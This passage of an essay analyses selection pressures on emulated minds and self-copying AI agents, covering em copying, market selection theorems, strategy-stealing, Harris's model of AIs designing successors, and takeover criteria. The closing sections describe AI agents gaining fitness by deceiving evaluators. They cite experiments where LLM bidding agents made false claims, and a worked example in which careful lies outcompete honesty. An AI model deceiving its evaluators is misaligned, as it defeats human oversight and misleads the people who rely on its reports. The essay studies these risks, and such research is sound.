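*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers much stronger forms of loyalty and acceptance of deletion. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An employer could save one member at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a lineage outbid its rivals for computers.

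### How much selection consent would take

Hanson doubts that the economy needs such devotion. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the gains from coordination that Shulman attributed to shared values. An em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less selection than loyalty to a superorganism would require.

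This reflects a more general objection, that employers need only people who will agree to copies at low wages, not saints or fanatics. If many people would agree already, the workforce need not differ much from ordinary humanity. Suppose employers want the thousand ablest workers who consent. If half of all able people consent, employers can find them among roughly the top two thousand. If only one in a hundred consents, employers must search about the top hundred thousand, and the difference in values between those who consent and those who don't starts to dominate the result.

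The objection works well for consent treated as a yes-or-no matter, because selection has little effect on a disposition that nearly everyone shares. It works less well for the lowest acceptable wage, which varies by degree. All the lawyers in the example consent at some wage, and the one who accepts the lowest still takes over the profession. This stops only when the wage falls to the cost of the hardware. Employers then choose by ability among everyone willing to work at that wage. In 1994 Hanson thought that few people who would make productive uploads would work for so little, and he expected investors to look for those with "the most extreme and pliable values."

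The economist Bryan Caplan thinks selection would go further than Hanson allows. At Econlib (2016), he asked why employers who could choose from all of humanity wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Most of the book's predictions about em society are based on how people usually behave, so they would fail if ems were this unusual. Caplan also concluded that such docile ems would be no serious threat to mankind. Replying to another reader in the comments, Hanson said that ems cost money even if nobody pays them, and that control is harder than it looks, as shareholders of public companies know. Employers would want docile ems only if they were also good at the job.

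### Bostrom on costly pleasures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what would become of the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and friendship. People enjoy them because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce. In one scenario, uploads that do nothing but repetitive work might have the greatest advantage. In another, uploads outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives to specialized modules, until the economy is full of complex systems and perhaps none of them is conscious. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic" for agents that remain conscious and keep such interests, and argues that agents that put all their resources into growth would outcompete them.

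Bostrom doubts that the need to show off ability would preserve valuable activities such as play and art among uploads. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow it, and wit or music may do the same for people. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce without them. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, as lenders today check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. Even if extravagant displays survived, they need not be worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

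Hanson's ems keep more of what Bostrom fears would be lost. They have friends, lovers and spectacular virtual surroundings, and selection removes only the "frills" that don't contribute enough to productivity in the long run. Jokes that hold a team together survive because they make it more productive. The two accounts differ mainly on how much of what people enjoy also makes them better workers, which neither Hanson nor Bostrom measures.

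Bostrom separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might continue indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. The second outcome is selection without elimination. Bostrom still calls it a disaster, because the growing majority would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. But he also allows that agents who reduce the eudaemonic share could be beneficial on balance if they enlarge the total. By that standard, a falling share is bad only if eudaemonic agents end up with less than they would otherwise have had.

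Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep even what they own. More productive neighbours might rob them or get laws passed in their own favour. Eudaemonic values might also become less common, if more eudaemonic agents lose their interest in play than other agents acquire one. Bostrom's remedy is a single authority that could change which behaviour is advantageous throughout the world.

### If every copy is kept

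New copies lower wages in Hanson's economy even if no old ones are deleted. Work also still concentrates in a few clans. If the population doubles every month, the share of it made up by an em that never copies itself falls by a factor of 4,096 in a year. Willingness to be copied and devotion to work remain advantages for the same reason.

Being at ease with ending is different, because it helps only where copies end. Shulman's superorganisms lose the most from a rule that keeps every copy. Their members work in short bursts so that the next copy can use the hardware, and their training methods involve thousands or millions of trial copies, most of which fail. But a superorganism could free nearly all of the hardware its used copies occupy by slowing them down instead of deleting them.

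The cost of slow retirement, which Hanson calls "very cheap", depends on how slowly the retired em runs and how fast the economy grows. An em at a thousand times human speed experiences about 720,000 hours in a calendar month. If it costs c a month to run, a task that takes it one of those hours costs c/720,000. Retiring the copy forever at a fraction s of its working speed requires an investment of s × c/r, where r is the monthly return. Retirement therefore costs 720,000 × s/r times as much as the task. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that investments grow as fast as the economy and that hardware prices stay the same.

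| Speed in retirement | Upkeep if the economy doubles monthly | Upkeep if it doubles every twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Full working speed | 1 million times the cost of the task | 150 million times |
| Human speed | 1,000 times | 150,000 times |
| A thousandth of human speed | about the same as the task | 150 times |
| A millionth of human speed | 0.1% of the task | 15% |

The right-hand column is close to Caplan's view. He finds monthly doubling incredible and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. With monthly doubling, retirement at a thousandth of human speed doubles the cost of a one-hour spur, which cancels most or all of the savings Hanson expects from spurs. Retirement at a millionth of human speed is affordable in both columns, but the retired em would experience about half a minute a year.

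Most ems could not pay for their own retirement. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's alternative to death as either enough investment income to run an em very slowly or an archived copy that somebody revives from time to time. But ems earn wages close to the cost of their hardware, so they have little to invest. A public guarantee would also fail because, as Bostrom argues, no plausible rate of growth could fund a minimum income for every upload if copying were unlimited. Even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to the square of time, while copies can multiply exponentially. The employer or clan that orders a copy would therefore have to pay for its retirement in advance.

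Such a charge would change which values spread, because selection would favor ems that accept a very slow life instead of ems that accept an end. Employers would make fewer spurs and keep each worker for longer. When they did make spurs, ems content to live half a minute a year would be about a thousand times cheaper to retire than ems that insisted on nine hours, and a million times cheaper than ems that insisted on human speed.

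The makeup of the population also depends on whether one counts copies or compute. Suppose each long-lived worker makes ten one-hour spurs a day and the economy doubles monthly. The number of retired spurs then settles at about 430,000 per long-lived worker, so they are nearly the whole population by number of copies. If they run at a thousandth of human speed, they use less than half as much compute as the long-lived workers. With one vote per em, the clans that had made the most spurs would win elections. Hanson thinks that system would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible.

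## Agents that earn and reinvest their own compute

Hanson's ems earn little more than their hardware costs, so they have almost nothing to invest. An AI agent that earned more than it cost to run, and could keep the difference, could buy compute and run more copies of itself. Customers would still influence its income, but the agent would decide how to divide that income between growth and anything else it valued. Economists who have studied the same choice among human investors find that, under certain conditions, wealth moves towards those who save more and predict better. It is less clear whether wealth would also move towards agents with particular final goals, the things an agent ultimately wants resources for.

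### Two agents that save at different rates

Suppose two agents start with 100 chips each, and each earns enough every year to buy one new chip for every two it owns. The saver reinvests 90% of its earnings, so its stock grows by 45% a year. The spender reinvests 60%, so its stock grows by 30% a year.

| Year | Saver's chips | Spender's chips | Spender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
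| 10 | 4,108 | 1,379 | 25% |
| 20 | 168,795 | 19,005 | 10% |
| 30 | 6.9 million | 262,000 | 3.6% |

After ten years the saver holds about 75% of the chips, though the spender has nearly fourteen times as many as it started with. If the total had been fixed at 200 chips and the shares had changed in the same way, the spender would have 50 chips instead of 1,379.

Wealth is a poor measure of how much an agent has done for its values so far. Over the first ten years, the spender spends the equivalent of 852 chips on things it cares about, and the saver only 445. The saver's total doesn't overtake the spender's until the seventeenth year. If the spender funds free tutoring, its values affect more people's lives than the saver's do for most of two decades, even as its share of the chips falls sharply.

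### The market selection theorems

In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni gave a rigorous version in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley gave another in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley work through a simple case where one of several events happens in each period, and traders buy claims that pay one unit if a particular event occurs and nothing otherwise. For AI agents, a claim might pay out in chips if demand for coding work rises next year.

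When all traders save the same fraction of their wealth and have logarithmic utility (so that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable to them), the price of a claim on an event is the average of the probabilities they give it, weighted by wealth. Each trader's share of wealth is then multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the price. Suppose demand rises in 60% of years, and two equally rich agents put the chance at 60% and 50%. A claim on a rise costs 0.55. The better forecaster's share goes from 50% to 54.5% after a year with a rise, or to 44.4% after a year without one. After a hundred years with sixty rises, it reaches 88%. Blume and Easley note that wealth shares change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

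When traders also differ in patience, each one's prospects depend on a single number:

**survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/b)**

The discount factor β measures how much a trader values consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. With logarithmic utility, it is also the fraction of wealth that the trader reinvests. The sum runs over the possible events, where p is an event's true probability and b is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero when the trader's beliefs match the true probabilities, and it grows as the beliefs get worse. Blume and Easley prove that a trader vanishes, meaning its consumption tends to zero, if any other trader has a higher index.

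| Agent | Wealth reinvested each period | Belief in an event with a true chance of 60% | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | −0.105 |
| B | 95% | 50% | −0.071 |
| C | 99% | 90% | −0.321 |

B ends up with nearly everything, although A forecasts better and C saves more. B's mistake sets it back about as much as reinvesting 2% less would, but it saves enough more than A to outweigh that. Market prices then come to reflect B's mistaken belief.

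The theorem assumes that markets are complete (claims exist for every event), that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and that traders live forever. The bound on resources explains why losing traders end up with almost nothing, unlike the spender, whose stock keeps growing. Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if the economy grows too quickly. Everyone then expects to be richer later, but traders differ in how much this makes them spend now, so their tastes begin to affect who survives.

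### Risk, learning and luck

Final goals don't appear in the survival index, but the theorem requires traders to dislike risk and to value an extra unit of consumption ever more highly as their consumption approaches zero. This excludes some goals people commonly imagine for AIs. For example, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that considers a thousand paperclips exactly a thousand times as good as one, because that agent is indifferent to risk.

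Attitudes to risk matter a lot if traders can't adjust how much they save. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* recounts Blume and Easley's earlier result that, if all traders save at the same rate, the fittest way to divide money among assets is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. This is the Kelly rule, which in these markets means dividing one's money in proportion to one's beliefs. According to *SRB Measures For Certain Markov Processes* (2009), a lone Kelly investor who knows the true probabilities comes to dominate a market in which everyone else follows some other simple fixed rule. A trader who can also choose how much to invest can survive with an inferior portfolio by consuming less.

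Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. If it follows the Kelly rule, it stakes 20% of its wealth each time, and its wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. The paperclip agent stakes everything, because that gives the highest expected total, and has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left after ten bets. Staking everything can do much better than the Kelly rule if a winner divides its winnings among copies that bet on separate events. About 60% of the copies then double their money in each round, and the lineage's total wealth grows by about 20%. If the copies all bet on the same event, a single loss ruins them all.

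Agents also have to learn the probabilities they bet on. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian learners with "no-regret" learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the evidence. A no-regret learner doesn't need such a list and adjusts its investments to limit its regret, which is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed portfolio in hindsight would have achieved.

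Easley and colleagues proved that an agent survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A Bayesian whose list contains the true model has constant expected regret, while the regret of a good no-regret learner may grow with the logarithm of time. With two possible events, this difference can cut the no-regret learner's wealth to roughly 1% of the Bayesian's after 10,000 periods. But if the true model is missing from the list, or if the Bayesian keeps making tiny random updating errors, the Bayesian vanishes instead. This selection can change which agents hold the wealth even if they all want the same things.

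The hypothesis can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists incomplete markets, fast-growing consumption, and a correlation between patience and beliefs, as when the most patient traders are also the most mistaken. AI agents seem likely to face incomplete markets, since nobody sells insurance against most of what could happen to them.

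New arrivals can undo the result too. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people die and newcomers replace them, so accurate forecasters don't live long enough to profit from their accuracy. The richest people at any time are those who made bold bets and won. In the even-odds gamble, suppose 1,000 agents stake everything each round on independent bets while 1,000 others follow the Kelly rule, and all start with one unit. After ten rounds, about six of the gamblers still have money, and they hold roughly 80% of the combined wealth. By the twentieth round, all of the gamblers have probably lost everything, but a steady supply of new ones would keep a lucky few among the richest. Restoring every ruined agent to one unit would have the same effect, so a policy of keeping all agents funded could make boldness more common among the richest.

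### Selection for patience

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to values in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He rejects the view that evolution inevitably favours selfishness. Animals don't plan by reasoning back from distant outcomes, so those with built-in drives to feed, fight and breed left more descendants than those without. Human parents plan better but can't reliably pass their values on to their children. Foundations have the same problem, because each new generation of staff pulls them back towards the values of the people available to hire.

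An agent that planned far ahead would gather resources whatever it wanted to do with them. If it could also pass its values on intact, selection would favour only patience, not any particular long-run goal. The saver in the example gains on the spender whether it saves for hospitals or for paperclips. Robin Hanson describes the same process in *On Evolved Values* and warns those who are content to pursue their present values that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

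But patience suits some goals better than others. An agent that wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today has to spend now, so it loses ground to one that saves to help more people later. Christiano accepts that concern for one's own near future would also fade. He is optimistic because what people say they want for the distant future is mostly altruistic. He expects a bargain among humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He acknowledges that people may give such answers partly to win approval. His estimate is also about human preferences, and a population of AI agents might start with a different mix.

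A commenter on the essay objected that agents that plan ahead and keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive competition from cruder designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory. The argument therefore applies to agents that already plan well and copy their values faithfully. It applies less to the period before such agents are common, when a built-in appetite for growth could still be an advantage.

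### Strategy-stealing and "locusts"

Christiano later generalized the idea as the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if an AI with bad goals could use a strategy to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could copy it and gain about as much. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should then expect to keep about 99% of the influence. Christiano considers the assumption a useful approximation that isn't strictly true. For example, if people invest only a tenth of their 99% in shaping the long-run future while the AIs invest all of their 1%, the AIs supply about 9% of the total investment.

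The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries build weapons that neither wants, or rival colonists waste resources racing to the same stars. Everyone would prefer to stop, so they have a reason to negotiate, and better technology may help them keep their promises. The second problem is harder, and arises when some values are at a disadvantage in competition even if nobody is wasting anything by their own standards.

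Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer can't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy it wants to turn into paperclips. It also can't negotiate a slower race, because the locust loses nothing it values by burning galaxies.

Valuing growth gives an agent no advantage over one that reinvests everything for some other reason. The locust gains only where faster growth destroys something that its rival wants to keep. Suppose both agents reinvest all their earnings at 50% a year, but the locust's stock grows by a further 1% a year because it burns things that the other agent would preserve. From equal starts, the locust holds two thirds of the total after seventy years. The other agent must also stop saving eventually if it is to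 use its wealth. It loses nothing by spending after the competition ends, but if the competition never ends, its share falls whenever it spends.

Carlsmith lists other values that may put an agent at a disadvantage. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, and some won't use the most efficient method if it causes suffering. Agents that protect people have to defend bodies that are easily harmed, and agents that stop to reflect may lose to those that don't. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

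An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can grow faster by not using compute to check them. Suppose a careful lineage uses enough compute on checking to cut its growth from 50% a year to 45%, while a careless one grows by the full 50%, but each year 5% of its compute ends up running agents that have lost the original goal. The part of the careless lineage that keeps the original goal then grows by only 42.5% a year, more slowly than the careful lineage. The careless lineage as a whole still takes a growing share of the total compute, so carelessness becomes more common while the goal it started with becomes rarer.

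The locust example shows that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail even among perfectly patient and competent agents. How much this matters depends on facts nobody yet knows. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare.

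Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself. The same question applies to Bostrom's uploads, which give up pleasures that would make them less competitive. Carlsmith still thinks the outcome could be very bad, and that the best futures would probably need substantial restraints on competition.

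### Expansion into new territory

Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, has proposed that expansion selects for expansionist values. Agents that want to spread, or that see little wrong with it, will tend to control more territory than agents that stop to consider the harm they might do. An agent that wants to avoid creating suffering may spend time working out how to colonize safely while a less scrupulous one sets off. Buhler expects this selection both between and within civilizations, though it would end within a civilization that fixed its values early.

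Buhler considers the thesis almost trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be. Christiano's reasoning suggests it could be weak, because agents with many different goals can expand first and act on their other values later. Scruples about expansion itself are harder to postpone.

The speed-of-light limit may weaken the effect further. A lineage that spreads in every direction fills a volume proportional to the cube of its speed, so one travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light fills only 2.8% more space than one travelling at 99%, however long they both continue. Carlsmith's locusts, which burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster, would therefore gain only about 3% more territory if they and their rivals expanded through separate regions. But if both headed for the same galaxies and the first to arrive kept each one, the slightly faster lineage would take nearly all of them.

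### Whether competition sustains cooperation

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition is less destructive than these accounts suggest. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. According to Millidge, this is because extra investment in any one ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism with limited energy can't be good at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, and when one becomes very common, its rivals gain by specializing against it, a form of frequency-dependent selection.

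He argues that competition also produced much of what people value. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism. AIs competing with one another might arrive at similar values for the same reasons.

Millidge himself says this requires agents with roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication, and repeated dealings that they remember. Suppose two agents each earn 3 a round by cooperating. An agent that cheats earns 5 once, and then 1 a round because its partner stops cooperating. Cooperating earns more in total if the chance of another round is above one half. If the cheat can come back under a new name, or is too strong to punish, cheating can earn more even above that threshold.

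Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents that lack the computing power to work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work it out every time might cooperate just as often without having any such value. If AIs could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and the values that evolved to prevent it would then serve no purpose.

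The strongest reply to Millidge is that an AI can copy itself. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer a distant province had to send a general, who might rebel. As Millidge acknowledges, an AI could send a copy of itself, which would remove one of the main limits on how large a single power can grow. Critics of the talk add that an agent with more chips can run copies of itself on them instead of looking for partners.

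The comparison with plankton is weaker for the same reason. A species of plankton can't quickly adapt to a new niche, so different species fill different niches. A successful AI could fine-tune its copies for many kinds of work while leaving their goals unchanged. The population might then contain thousands of specialists but only a few sets of values. This uniformity would last only as long as values passed reliably from copy to copy. The copies' values might diverge, and some copies might start to reproduce on their own account, a problem that Millidge calls "mind cancer".

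Agents could also merge. An AI that wanted paperclips and had 99% of the bargaining power might combine with one that wanted staples, and the merged agent would put 99% of its effort into paperclips and 1% into staples. The staple-making agent would no longer exist, but its goal would keep a guaranteed share of resources. If the two had stayed separate, both would have survived, but the share devoted to staples might have shrunk towards zero.

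Critics also distinguish cooperation as a tactic from friendship. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does, whereas a friend cares about the other's welfare for its own sake. Companies keep promises and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. Millidge agrees that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness. He claims only that it can, and that it did in human evolution. He also accepts that cooperation among AIs might exclude humans.

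Millidge suggests making as many of the early AIs as possible share human values, since a large majority would have good reason to unite against an agent that threatened them all. These AIs would have to act while they were still a majority. If agents that reinvested like the spender began with 99% of the chips, and agents that reinvested like the saver began with 1%, the savers would own most of the chips after about 42 years.

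## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

An agent that copies itself passes on its values unless something goes wrong, but an AI that designs its successor may produce a program very different from itself. Good performance in one generation therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in the next. In April 2026, Harris analyzed how selection works in this case, using a model in which AIs write the next generation of AIs and people decide how much compute each AI's descendants receive.

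### Programs on a branching tree

Every point on Harris's tree is a program, and every branch leads from a program to a successor it might design. When program m runs, it proposes program n with probability Qₙₘ, and the probabilities of all its possible successors add up to one. These probabilities follow from the program's code and its random numbers, so people don't control them, but people do control m's fitness, fₘ, through the compute they allocate to its descendants. They might base the allocation on task scores or on their own judgement after talking to the AI.

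If y is the amount of compute running each program, the next generation is:

**yₙ(t+1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)**

Suppose 100 units of compute run a program with a fitness of 1.2. The program proposes one design three quarters of the time and a second design one quarter of the time. The next generation then has 90 units running the first design and 30 running the second.

In Harris's model, no line of descent returns to an earlier design. Harris justifies this by the number of possible programs, since about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs are small enough to fit in a terabyte. The population therefore keeps moving to new programs, whereas standard biological models allow mutations to reverse, so the population settles into a steady mix. The model's tree structure also rules out merging two codebases, although Boudry and Friederich regard such mixing as typical of AI development.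 Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, and the AIs in the model don't respond to rivals or people by changing how they design successors.

### The lineage exponent

Suppose programs A and B start with 100 units of compute each. A has a fitness of 2, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. B has a fitness of 1. Half of B's successors have a fitness of 0, and the other half have a fitness of 1.5, as do all their descendants.

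| Generation | Compute of A's lineage | Compute of B's lineage | B's lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 240 | 75 | 24% |
| 5 | 415 | 253 | 38% |
| 8 | 717 | 854 | 54% |
| 20 | 6,390 | 110,842 | 95% |

A has higher fitness than B, and A's immediate successors have higher average fitness than B's (1.2 versus 0.75). B's lineage still outgrows A's, because some of B's successors start a line that grows faster than any line descended from A.

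Harris measures this long-run growth with the lineage exponent:

**gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows**

Here Zₙ(s) is the compute running n's descendants after s generations, per unit of compute that ran n at the start. The exponent is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, which is the geometric mean, across generations, of the descendants' average fitness. It is 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B.

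A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. A successor's fitness differs from its parent's by a half in the first generation, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. A lineage that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2, but one that improves twice and then gets worse can never exceed 1.75. Its descendants may keep multiplying by nearly 1.75 each generation while their share of the population tends to zero. When Harris says that such a lineage "dies out", this refers only to its share.

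A similar problem occurs in coding agents that rewrite their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between an agent's score on a coding benchmark and its potential for self-improvement. They propose judging an agent by the combined scores of its descendants. This measure resembles the lineage exponent but uses test results instead of growth in compute. Skill at improving programs can also depend on the underlying model. According to a review, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), STOP, a system that revises its own method of improving code, benefited from these revisions when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

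### Takeover and declining fitness

Harris's takeover criterion divides all programs into two groups, S and T. If S has the higher long-run growth factor, its share of the population tends to 100%. Some growth factors never settle on one value, for example when fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones combined. The criterion therefore requires the lowest long-run value for S to exceed the highest for T.

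To prove it, Harris chooses two numbers, a and b, that lie between the two growth factors, with a smaller than b. After enough generations, T's size stays below aᵗ and S's stays above bᵗ. T's share is then at most:

**aᵗ / (aᵗ + bᵗ) = 1 / (1 + (b/a)ᵗ)**

A's share tends to zero because b is larger than a. With a = 1.3 and b = 1.4, it is below 0.1% after a hundred generations. The criterion doesn't determine the outcome when two lines have equal exponents. For example, if one line always has a fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of t/(t+1) in generation t, both have an exponent of 1, but the second line's share still tends to zero.

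Nothing so far ensures that the winning lineage has high fitness. Suppose each program can propose only one successor, and that successor has half its designer's fitness. Fitness then falls forever, and selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one type for it to act on. In the Price equation, the whole change comes from the transmission term.

Harris points out that an AI might need to design a successor worse than itself, because a temporary drop might be necessary for later success. Such drops occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents that Müller and colleagues placed near the border of the ecosystem scenario. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the line leading to the best agent twice went through a version that scored lower than its parent. The system kept earlier agents in an archive and could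 return to any of them. A variant that always built on the latest working version did worse.

### The locking condition

Harris rules out permanent decline with a condition called η-locking. It requires every program to propose a "locked" copy of itself with probability at least η (eta), a fixed number above zero. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and proposes only locked copies as successors.

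Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and starts with 100 units of compute. As before, fitness halves with each new design, but now 1% of each program's successors are locked copies.

| Generation | Total compute | Share running locked copies of the first program | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 202 | 2% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 108 | 7% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 43 | 37% | 0.87 |
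| 5 | 37 | 86% | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1,026 | 99.8% | 2.00 |

Without the locked copies, about 3 units would be left in generation 5 and almost nothing after that.

Harris proves that, under η-locking, mean fitness converges to f\*, the highest value that any program on the tree can reach or approach, provided that f\* is finite. The proof uses a threshold slightly below f\*. Some locked line has a fitness above the threshold and so grows faster than the threshold rate. Everything except such lines grows no faster than that rate. Programs with a fitness at or below the threshold can't exceed it. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a fraction η of their successors to the fast locked lines, so what remains grows by a factor of at most (1 − η)f\*, which is below the threshold if the threshold is close enough to f\*. By the takeover criterion, the fast locked lines then make up the whole population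 in the long run.

A weaker condition, that every program has some minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, would not be enough. The population's long-run growth factor would be at least η times f\*, but mean fitness could rise and fall for ever. The limit on fitness also matters. Without it, a new design can be so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are failures. Mean fitness then reaches ever higher peaks, but at any time a large majority of programs may have a fitness of zero.

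### Parents that stop running

Every program in Harris's model runs for only one generation, and its compute then passes to its successors. A program survives only if one of its successors is a copy of it. The model therefore doesn't describe a population that keeps all its agents, although one lineage can still overtake another while both grow.

Keeping the parents is not a substitute for locking copies. Suppose that, in the halving example without locking, people leave every program running on the compute it already has, and each program designs successors only once. The total then levels off at about 628 units. With locking, the copies of the first program pass that figure in the tenth generation and keep doubling. Harris's result is guaranteed if people retain faithful copies and keep giving them compute at the rate the original earned. An archived file that receives no compute doesn't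 meet this condition, and neither does an old model that people keep running at a constant size.

The model also assumes that a program's fitness never changes. In practice, customers compare an old model with newer ones, so a copy that had rapid growth in its first year may have none in its fifth. If that happens, the guarantee no longer holds, even with perfect copying.

Where the condition holds, keeping agents makes selection more reliable and does little to protect minority values, whose share still tends to zero if they lower fitness. High fitness also need not benefit people. Harris shows that if the average benefit varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below, expected benefit converges to its value at maximum fitness, which could be low. If a single bad program could do unlimited damage, expected benefit may not converge to that value.

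### When deceiving evaluators adds to fitness

Harris then splits fitness into a part from real capability and a part from deceiving evaluators, and assumes that these parts add, so f = f_C + f_D, and that they evolve independently. Independence means that a program can combine any reachable level of capability with any reachable strategy of deception, and that neither affects how the other changes in its successors.

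With locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness then both converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3, total fitness converges to 1.8. Neither contribution can exceed its maximum, so the total can approach 1.8 only if both approach their maximums.

The result depends more on the two parts of fitness being independent than on their being added. If they were multiplied, fitness would still be highest where both were at their maximum. But suppose the most effective deception uses resources and so lowers a program's capability by 0.5. A fully deceptive program then has a total fitness of at most 1.3, less than the 1.5 of a fully capable honest program. An ability that helps with both deception and capability, such as predicting what people will believe, would have the opposite effect.

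Harris doesn't analyse punishment, but the same result covers it if f_D includes the penalties. Deception's contribution to fitness reaches its maximum, which can occur when there is no deception. If honesty contributes zero and every deceptive strategy contributes less, selection favours honesty. But a lie might add 0.3 if nobody catches it and subtract 0.7 if somebody does. A crude lie that evaluators catch 60% of the time would then contribute −0.3 on average, while a careful lie that they catch 10% of the time would contribute 0.2. Selection would favour careful lies most, followed by honesty and then crude lies. Harris suggests that objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

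Experiments with language models support the assumption that deception can give an agent an advantage without any gain in ability. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents built on six models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The client, played by another model, saw the agents' claims but not their real abilities. Even without permission to deceive, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of one-shot bids. An agent could revise its written strategy after a bidding session. Where the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of the agent built on Alibaba's Qwen model from 12% to 56%, and the agent made false claims more often.

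More lying didn't always help agents win. In one-shot bidding without revision, permission to deceive made deceptive statements more common, but no model won more than 12% of its bids. Ying and colleagues also studied only a single revision by each agent and did not copy the winners. Their results bear on how deception might enter a population and how it might benefit agents, but not on how far it would spread.

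### A simulated alignment test

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied how deception spreads among models that people copy according to their scores on an alignment test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its signal is its effect on the test score, and its value is the good or harm it does in use. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

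*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier write-up of the project, describes runs of 100 generations with 300 models, each holding 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. Each test question activates a random tenth of the pool, and a model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs it holds. At the usual strength of selection, a model that scores 0.1 higher leaves about 65% more copies. A belief's value has no direct effect on copying.

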